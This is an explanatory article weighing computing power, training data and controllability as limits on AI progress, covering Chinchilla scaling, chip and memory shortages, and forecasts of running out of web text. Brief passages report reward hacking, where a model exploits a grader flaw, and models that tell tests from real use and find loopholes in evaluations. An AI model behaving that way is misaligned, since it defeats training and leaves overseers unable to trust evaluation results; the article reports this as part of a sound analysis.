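# What limits AI progress: data, computing power or control of the models

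## What counts as a limit on AI progress

Chatbots, coding agents and similar AI systems run on large neural networks, which are programs with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these parameters by training the network on examples. How fast the systems improve depends on what developers can put into training and what they can do with the trained network. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), published in TIME, describes the three inputs usually named: computing power, data, and algorithms, meaning methods that get the same result from less of the other two. The computing power used for training has grown from around 700,000 operations for the first artificial neural network, in 1957, to an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros) for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

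Researchers and companies disagree about which input now limits progress. Some point to the supply of good training data and some to computing power, or "compute". Others point to developers' ability to make large models behave as intended, which Henshall's list leaves out. Another view is that none of these determines the pace of progress.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. To build one, developers first gather text, images and code as training data, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

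In the next stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a sequence. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. After trillions of these steps, the developer has a base model with broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It also uses more data than any other stage. The models can be very large. For example, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

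In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it on worked examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A program can grade mathematics and code automatically by checking an answer or running a test. A task packaged with its tools and an automatic grader is called an RL environment. RL needs far less human text than pre-training does, but it needs tasks that teach something useful and graders that a model cannot fool. It also takes a lot of chip time, because the model has to write many attempts for grading and much of the chips' capacity sits idle while it writes.

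How much compute should go to RL is unsettled. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share was about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters and about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so the increase with model size is more informative than the exact percentages. That increase is consistent with a January 2026 report by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling up compute for RL.

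The stages also make the inputs harder to separate. *K2-Horizon* (2026) pre-trained a family of six models, which has an unusually full public record, on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data. Other AI models produced this text, so part of the training data came from using compute. For the largest of the six, *K2-Horizon* then ran RL separately for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged the resulting specialists into one model.

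Running a finished model is called inference, and every question uses more compute. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so using more compute for inference can improve the answer. An analyst at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, judges that extra inference is often a more efficient use of compute than reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a model can already solve at all. But RL can enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before.

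The remaining input, method, comes from researchers and experiments, and the experiments are expensive. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. A shortage of compute may therefore first reduce the number of ideas a company can test.

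### What makes a constraint binding

The idea of a binding constraint comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which reforms a poor country should attempt first, since no government can attempt them all. They proposed ranking obstacles by how much welfare would rise if each became slightly smaller, and starting with the highest-ranked. Mathematically, this marginal gain is the constraint's multiplier, sometimes called its shadow price. An obstacle's size is a poor guide to this gain. For example, very high taxes on foreign borrowing may barely reduce a country's welfare if its firms see little worth investing in.

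In AI, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given time, while more of the others would help little. An input can be scarce and expensive without being the binding constraint, and easing one constraint usually makes another one binding.

During inference, the factor that limits speed can depend on how many people are using the system, even when the hardware and model stay the same. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla calculate how quickly a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can serve the model Kimi K2.6. The chips have to do arithmetic and move the model's parameters out of memory. They can do both at once, so the total time is roughly the time the slower job takes. For requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, moving data is slower until about 870 people are using the rack at once, so faster arithmetic would not make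 the rack faster. Beyond that point, arithmetic is slower and faster memory would not help.

Training behaves more smoothly, and the best-known formula for it is from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted an equation to the results. It bears the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their findings:

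loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of training removes. The reducible loss is the sum of the term with N, which is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term with D, which is the penalty for finite data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If the stock of data is fixed, extra compute can go only into a larger model or into repeating the same text, which helps up to a point.

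Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens and a model with 100 billion parameters. The table shows what the formula implies for that model and some larger ones.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Training operations | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 0.074 | 0.084 | 0.158 |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.118 |
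| 10 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^26 | 0.015 | 0.084 | 0.099 |
| 100 billion | 150 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.118 |
| 1 trillion | 150 trillion | 9 × 10^26 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.078 |

Making the model ten times larger cuts the reducible loss from about 0.158 to 0.118. Another tenfold increase cuts it only to 0.099, and no model size brings it below 0.084, because the data penalty doesn't change. At the starting point, data and model size limit progress equally, since ten times the data would reduce the loss as much as ten times the parameters, for the same number of operations. At 1 trillion parameters, a further tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by about 0.018, while a tenfold increase in data reduces it by 0.040. Data is then the binding constraint, although a larger model still helps a little.

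These coefficients are historical, and the example is only an illustration. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published graph and found that the fit was off. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had skewed the predictions further. Their own estimate of the loss is 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. With those numbers, the same step from 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters takes the reducible loss from about 0.104 to 0.064, and the floor drops to about 0.032. The correction also changes the diagnosis for the same model. At 100 billion parameters, a tenfold larger model now reduces the loss roughly twice as much as tenfold more data, so the limit is size, and with it compute. The two reductions become equal only near 1 trillion parameters.

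Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to grow model and data in equal proportion has held up better than the constants in their Chinchilla formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice after altering the original analysis in several ways. Newer formulas predict more accurately. On one set of training runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extended to larger models. The original experiments also stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, far below the sizes in the table. The Chinchilla formula covers text prediction in pre-training, but not RL or how much useful ability a given fall in loss brings.

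### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

In the formula, D counts tokens as if they were all equally useful for training, but data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses this division, which its author credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity is a shortage of more of the same, such as Wikipedia articles or coding environments at a level of difficulty already in the collection. When quality is short, the data shows the skill, but badly, and the remedy might be step-by-step solutions by experts or just a better filter. Coverage is short when the skill does not appear in the data at all. For example, few documents record how to operate the machines in a factory, and a collection may hold thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but nothing on how an analyst builds one.

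The distinction matters because some data problems are harder to fix than others. Better data can partly make up for having less of it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better. Gaps in coverage take more work to fill, because somebody has to record the missing work or build an environment in which a model can practise it. Predictions about running out of data have often covered only part of the problem. For example, Henshall reported a forecast by Epoch researchers that developers would exhaust high-quality language data by 2026. That forecast covered the stock of good text and did not address whether anyone could build enough RL environments.

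### Controllability and its two parts

Controllability is how well developers can make a model do what they intend, notice when it does not, and stop or correct it. Developers can't buy it by the unit, as they can chips or tokens, and increasing it may take compute and data. To test whether it is a binding constraint, we can still ask how much sooner the next advance would arrive if developers had a cheap, reliable method of control tomorrow.

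Controllability includes reliability in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models make up facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice. Agents, which act on their own over many steps, are riskier because a person has less chance to step in before an error does damage. According to the report, current techniques make such failures less common, but not rare enough for many high-stakes settings.

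The other part is safety in high-stakes use, meaning whether a developer can rule out severe harm, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or acting outside anyone's control. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Testing has also become harder. The same report notes that models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a good result gives less assurance than it used to.

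A model can do well on reliability and badly on safety, or the reverse. A customer-service bot that misquotes the refund policy once in fifty conversations is unreliable, and its owner may withdraw it, but its mistakes don't endanger anyone's life. A model may complete nearly every task correctly, yet its developer may be unable to show that it is safe to release. Unreliability mostly drives away a few customers at a time, whereas an unresolved safety problem can hold up the model's release.

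### A stronger model, a released model and wide use

"Progress" can mean that a laboratory has trained a stronger model, that a company has released one, or that people and firms have started using it routinely. These can happen far apart in time. Companies run some models internally that outsiders know little about, and organisations may take years to work out how to use a model after its release.

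Training a stronger model, releasing it and putting it to wide use depend on data, computing power and control in different ways. Training takes data, methods, and compute for both experiments and the final run. It also depends on control, most directly because of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, so that training strengthens the wrong behaviour. By the time of release, training data is no longer a limit, but safety testing, building safeguards or a lack of chips to serve the model can still hold it back. Wide use requires inference compute for every request, enough reliability for the job, data that covers the particular trade, and people changing how they work. A shortage of inference chips could therefore slow adoption while training continued, and a company that could not show its best model was safe might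 still train stronger ones.

A limit can also apply to a single laboratory without applying to the whole world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and the other best-resourced frontier developers together probably used under half. A laboratory that is short of chips can get more by outbidding other buyers, but the world's total supply can grow only as factories and power plants are built.

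### Signs that a constraint binds

No one can observe a multiplier directly, so economists look for symptoms. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use four: the scarce input should have a high price, more of it should bring more growth, firms should be trying to get around the shortage, and firms that need little of the input should do better than those that need a lot.

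Most of this applies to AI, with some care. The clearest sign of a limit is a rising price for chips, expert-written data or access to the best models. But prices can be misleading when sellers ration. Santos and Hani give the example of subsidised electricity, where the tariff is low but customers face power cuts. Similarly, a chatbot provider can respond to a shortage by capping use while keeping the monthly fee the same. Developers quoted in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* interpret rate limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of such a shortage.

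Shifts in budgets are another sign of a limit, since a company that moves money from one input to another presumably expects the next dollar to help more there. The company may be wrong, or it may be following its rivals. Attempts to work around a shortage can be easier to see. Developers can use synthetic data to make up for a lack of human text, and they can train on a competitor's outputs to save on both data and experiments. But they may do either because it is cheap, even without an acute shortage.

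A delayed release is evidence of a particular limit only if the cause is stated. The delay might mean that a safety test failed, that the company had too few chips to serve the model, or that the model was not good enough to sell. Slower gains are the hardest sign to interpret. In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in an input improves a model less than the one before, even when nothing is in short supply, and test scores flatten as models approach full marks. If gains picked up again when developers got more of one input and little else changed, that would suggest the input had been the limit.

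## The case that computing power is the limit

In early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in the computing power used to train AI models would soon slow. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing power as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular, an increase of a little over fivefold a year. CSET argued that this growth could not last because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion among the processors training them. It expected researchers to turn to better algorithms and more specialised systems.

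The slowdown did not happen. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 20 times as many as GPT-4. The obstacles CSET identified were real, but companies spent far more than before to get past them. Anyone who now argues that compute is the limit has to explain why more spending won't overcome that limit.

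### Why compute comes first on this view

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that models improve because developers use more compute for training and inference, and that the other inputs matter mainly because they let developers use more of it. The most important algorithms have been general methods that keep improving as compute grows, a point the computer scientist Rich Sutton made in a 2019 essay. Researchers may also need compute to find such algorithms.

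Developers can also use compute to produce data, above all in reinforcement learning. The training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used an estimated few tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and the model's attempts to solve them produced trillions of tokens that it could learn from.

Compute is also the largest cost of developing a frontier model, at about half the total. That alone doesn't make it the limit on progress, because the argument depends more on whether better methods need more compute, which Epoch AI treats as a key uncertainty. If they don't, models could improve faster than Epoch AI projects.

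### Four constraints on training runs to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Six more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about 2 × 10^29, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow. The table counts chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI compute.

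| Constraint | Available for one run by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW), across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| AI chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | At most about nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

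The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then need to grow only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

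On the supply side, it projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW of that going to uses other than AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 GW, only a little more than the run needs.

Chip supply was a looser limit. The run would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, so if one laboratory could get a fifth of the world's output, factories would have to make about 100 million in total. In Epoch AI's central projection, a single run could have 100 million to itself, enough for 9 × 10^29 operations.

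Latency is the delay from steps that have to happen in order. In each round of training, data passes through the model's layers one after another and then back again before the next round can begin. At every layer, the chips have to exchange results. Processing more data per round spreads the delay over more data, but beyond a certain amount the extra data improves the model little. Latency was the most distant of the four limits. The estimate for data had the widest range, since nobody knew how much images, video and synthetic text would help.

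Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit and chips the second. But it also thought power might be easier to expand than chip production. Many companies can build power stations, and with three to five years' notice they could add a great deal of capacity. Powering the chips would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. A new chip factory, by contrast, needs enormous investment and highly specialised workers. Which limit came first therefore depended partly on how early companies started building for their future electricity needs.

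*AI in 2030* kept the main conclusion that the largest training runs would reach about 10^29 operations by 2030, but raised the estimate of the power they would need to about 10 GW. The earlier estimate assumed much longer runs, but by 2025 their length seemed to have settled at around two months. Epoch AI now saw investment as the largest uncertainty, because runs of this size would need hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors would pay for it only if models kept becoming more useful.

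So far the money has been available. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's construction plans, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year.

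Another, less obvious limit in the 2025 report is the share of the world's installed AI compute that one training run can use. A frontier run used about 2.5% while it was under way. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and installed compute grows 2.3-fold, as the report projected, that share roughly doubles every year and reaches 20% in 2028. By the 2024 reasoning about power, one company could put at most about 26% of AI capacity into a run, so growth in the size of runs would have to slow soon afterwards. But the date depends heavily on how fast installed compute grows. If it grew 3.3-fold a year instead, a run would not reach 26% until after 2030.

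### The supply chain, link by link

TSMC, a Taiwanese company with about 90% of the world's advanced chip production, makes the logic chips that do the arithmetic in AI chips. In a step called advanced packaging, it joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's parameters and feed them to the logic chips at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Epoch AI estimates that logic production takes place about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before. Existing factories can therefore fill an order within months, but new ones take years to build.

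*台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, gives the current schedule for logic chips. TSMC announced another factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona factory is finished, but volume production will not start until the third quarter of 2027. The company has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans to invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026.

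Logic manufacturing was the least constrained part of the AI chip supply chain in 2025. The four largest US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that logic supply will tighten over the next few years as AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometre process.

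A shortage can ease quickly, as it did with chip packaging. In late 2024 and early 2025, the same four companies took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. But TSMC expanded that capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. During 2025 the packaging shortage eased, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce instead.

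Demand for HBM rose partly because each chip now carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. New US export controls had closed off the Chinese market, but the four designers still used almost the whole supply in the second half of 2025. HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them.

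In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the memory shortage was likely to continue through 2027. SK Hynix has since warned that it could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). *Rekordprofit az SK Hynixnél a chiphiány közepette* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), a Hungarian report on the same SK Hynix results, puts demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at more than twice the supply. It also notes that the head of the computer maker Acer thinks such a long shortage is impossible.

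SK Hynix benefits when customers expect scarcity, so its forecast deserves some skepticism. Its contracts are better evidence, because buyers have committed to them. More than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 is under long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*). But memory has a long history of booms and busts, and an operating margin of 80% gives every producer a reason to expand. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity this year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025.

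The last link is electricity, and the main difficulty is delivering enough of it in one place. Only the largest power plants can generate enough for a 10 GW training run. Developers can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, while the most recent US power stations above 3 GW took around five. Total generation is a smaller difficulty. *AI in 2030* projects that AI data centres will use between 1.2% and 2.4% of the world's electricity in 2030, depending on how fast their demand grows. The upper figure is close to the share that the International Energy Agency projects for electric vehicles.

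Developers can get around part of this by building their own gas generators, combining solar panels with batteries, or splitting a training run between sites. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, one of several to have held the record for computing capacity, has about 1.1 GW. At that pace, the power record would grow from that size to 10 GW in a little under three years, if grids and suppliers could keep up.

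### Whether the tightest link moved from power to chips

It is doubtful that electric power was the main limit on computing in 2024 and 2025, although a common account says it was and that chips and memory took its place in 2026. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI ranked electric power first among the limits it expected by 2030, but it also found that shortages of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were already holding back chip production. According to its later figures on components, packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and HBM took its place during 2025.

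If electricity had been a tighter limit than the supply of chips, finished chips should have piled up unused. There was some delay in installing them. About 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation, assuming that installation takes one or two quarters. But the delay was getting shorter at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and is the only company whose figures the article gives. It reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year.

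The evidence for the second half is better. TSMC loses money if it builds factories that its customers can't use, so it has reason to check whether they will have enough power. In October 2026 it told investors that it had considered data centre construction, electricity supply and its customers' finances, and that demand still exceeded what it could make. A Korean report on the earnings call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (Park, 2026), adds that the company had sent teams to the United States to inspect power supplies and data centre projects. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

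TSMC was also trying to reassure investors during a fall in Asian chip shares, so its forecast is less persuasive than its spending. Its message was not entirely consistent either. *台积电季度净利润创新高* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, called the gap between supply and demand large but said he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

Some industry analysts also see power as the lesser problem. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of the analyst Patel's views, reports his prediction that the United States can add about 20 GW a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, while logic and memory chips hold back AI. Ganglani, however, attributes part of the roughly 50% fall in SK Hynix's shares from their mid-year peak to investors' worries about continuing bottlenecks in data centre construction.

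Chips were probably a tighter limit than power worldwide in all three years. The scarce component shifted from packaging to memory, and logic is likely to be next. Power shortages can still delay projects at particular sites or in particular regions. A training run that needs several gigawatts is much more vulnerable to them than a chatbot that can run in many smaller data centres.

### How fast the supply of compute is growing

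Supply is growing quickly despite these shortages. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock had grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock includes several years of sales and still reflects the jump of 2023. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards that rate, which is about half the rate at which frontier training compute has grown since 2020.

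A new chip design can suddenly increase the supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

Capacity for inference has also grown faster than raw compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Its index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. This matters for agents because they work with long inputs, and the chips must repeatedly fetch stored information about those inputs from memory.

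### Whether demand for tokens will outrun supply

Epoch AI's May 2026 compute estimate addresses wide use of AI more directly than training. It compares the number of tokens that chips could produce with the number that people might want. The supply figure is based on all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, being used to run a model like Kimi K2.6, with every user receiving at least 35 tokens a second.

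In theory, a rack of 72 GB200 chips could produce about 640,000 output tokens a second for short requests. Epoch AI then compared its formula with 111 real test runs and allowed for the inefficiencies they revealed, which reduced the figure to 400,000. For all the chips together, the result depends on how much text the model has to read for each answer of 1,000 tokens:

- 20 billion output tokens a second if the input is 8,000 tokens, as in general use
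- 6 billion if it is 25,000 tokens, which is typical of coding agents
- 0.5 billion if it is 128,000 tokens, as in long agent sessions

The supply of computing power grows about 3.4-fold a year. This is the growth rate of arithmetic capacity, which limits the supply in the long run because memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

The demand estimate starts with the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47% of whom used AI every day in mid-2025. At Meta, 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as many, together they would need about 0.2 billion output tokens a second. Apple reportedly allows some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At that rate, all the daily users together would need about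 4 billion output tokens a second.

Epoch AI takes demand to be growing about tenfold a year, since both Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have grown at that rate. Demand then gains on supply by a factor of 10/3.4, or 2.9, each year. The time until the two are equal, in years, is ln(supply/demand) / ln(2.9), which gives these results:

| Starting supply (output tokens a second) | Demand of 4 billion | Demand of 0.2 billion |
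|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 18 months | Just over 4 years |
| 6 billion | About 5 months | About 3 years |
| 0.5 billion | Already short | 10 months |

At the middle supply figure, the shortage begins either almost at once or near the end of the decade. Demand is growing so fast that a shortage is likely eventually, but the estimated date depends mostly on a guess about how much computing power engineers would use.

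Both ends of that guess rest on weak evidence. Apple's $300 is a cap for some of its staff, and few companies use AI as heavily as Meta. Both figures also leave out everyone who isn't a software engineer. Actual traffic was lower than the high estimate. Exponential View, a research publication, estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. At 25 input tokens per output token, that is about 0.2 billion output tokens a second, the low end of the range. The tenfold growth rate is also uncertain, because it mixes large and small models over a period when prices changed.

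The supply figure could be too low or too high. It counts only GB200 and GB300 chips, which had about 40% of the world's AI compute. If the rest served models equally well, supply would be 2.5 times larger and every date in the table would move back by about ten months. But many chips are used for training and experiments, which would cancel much of the gain. The supply figure is also from the end of 2025, while some of the evidence on demand is from 2026.

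Serving models also becomes more efficient every year. According to Epoch AI, the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Users can therefore move to a smaller model that does what a large one did a year earlier. That slows the growth of demand for large models, although falling prices also make new uses worthwhile. Starting from 6 billion tokens, if agent capacity continued to grow 4.6-fold a year, that would delay the shortage only from about five months to six at the high demand figure, and from about three years to a little over four at the low one.

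Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, without cutting them off. Some of this already happens. Scientific American reports that ChatGPT by default chooses a model to suit each question, and that Anthropic began to offer its smaller Sonnet model as the default. These measures save computing power even when there is no shortage, so they don't prove that there is one.

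A shortage at one company can also come from a bad forecast. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, and that laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. Few companies would have ordered enough chips for that growth, even if chips were plentiful.

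Heavy demand for inference does not have to stop training from growing. A better-trained model can often reach the same quality with less inference, and *AI in 2030* estimates that ten times the training compute cuts the inference compute needed to about a tenth. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could get the same results with 10 units for each, a total of 20 instead of 101. This gives laboratories a reason to keep training and inference compute at similar levels, as long as the trade-off holds.

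### How much room the leading laboratories have

The world's output of chips does not yet limit the leading laboratories, because they can still buy a larger share of it. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. It and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Google owned around a quarter of the stock, but about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business, which includes business use of Gemini and outside customers.

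This is a serious objection to the claim that compute already limits the training of stronger models. When a leading laboratory buys a larger share of compute, others get less, so a shortage may first affect smaller developers and the price of renting chips.

Chinese developers have less computing power to work with. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

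Even the leading American companies will reach a limit if they keep increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. With competition from Google, Meta and xAI, they would reach the limit sooner.

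After that, the laboratories' computing power could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that, it expects frontier compute to grow more slowly from around the end of the decade, though even flat spending would keep adding new and better chips for years.

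## The case that data is the limit

Extra chips speed up training only if developers have something useful to train on. In the early 2020s, people who expected data to hold AI back mostly worried that developers would run out of internet text. Later, the concern was the quality of that text. The argument today is that some skills hardly appear in training data, and that developers need experts to help teach those skills to models.

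### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when developers would use up the text that people have published online. A 2024 revision estimates how much text the indexed web contains. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, and an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens in total. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the researchers estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

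They then lowered their estimate because only 10 to 40% of web text seemed good enough for training after duplicates were removed. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which they thought could increase the usable supply three- to fivefold. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full projection, which also allowed for limits on compute, gave a median date of 2028 for the text running out, within a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a model on more text than its size calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they did this heavily, the text would run out about a year sooner.

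Other sources of text looked unpromising. Social media and private messages might contain another two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Paying people to write would cost too much. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

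By 2024 people in the industry were calling the expected shortage a "data wall". Models kept improving anyway. Forethought judges that the limited supply of good web text slowed progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. The size of that slowdown is a guess, because nobody can observe how 2025 would have gone with more web text.

The forecast may still turn out to be right. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out when a training run reached about 5 × 10^28 operations. Grok 4 used about a hundredth of that in 2025, and at fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach the full amount in just under three years. Some of the compute now goes to RL, which needs little human text, so the text could run out later than that. Villalobos and colleagues also thought developers would probably get past the shortage and keep improving AI with synthetic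 data, other kinds of data and more efficient training.

### What better text is worth

Token counts overstate the supply of useful text, because developers discard most web text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) that one widely used filter keeps about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its source collection of web pages.

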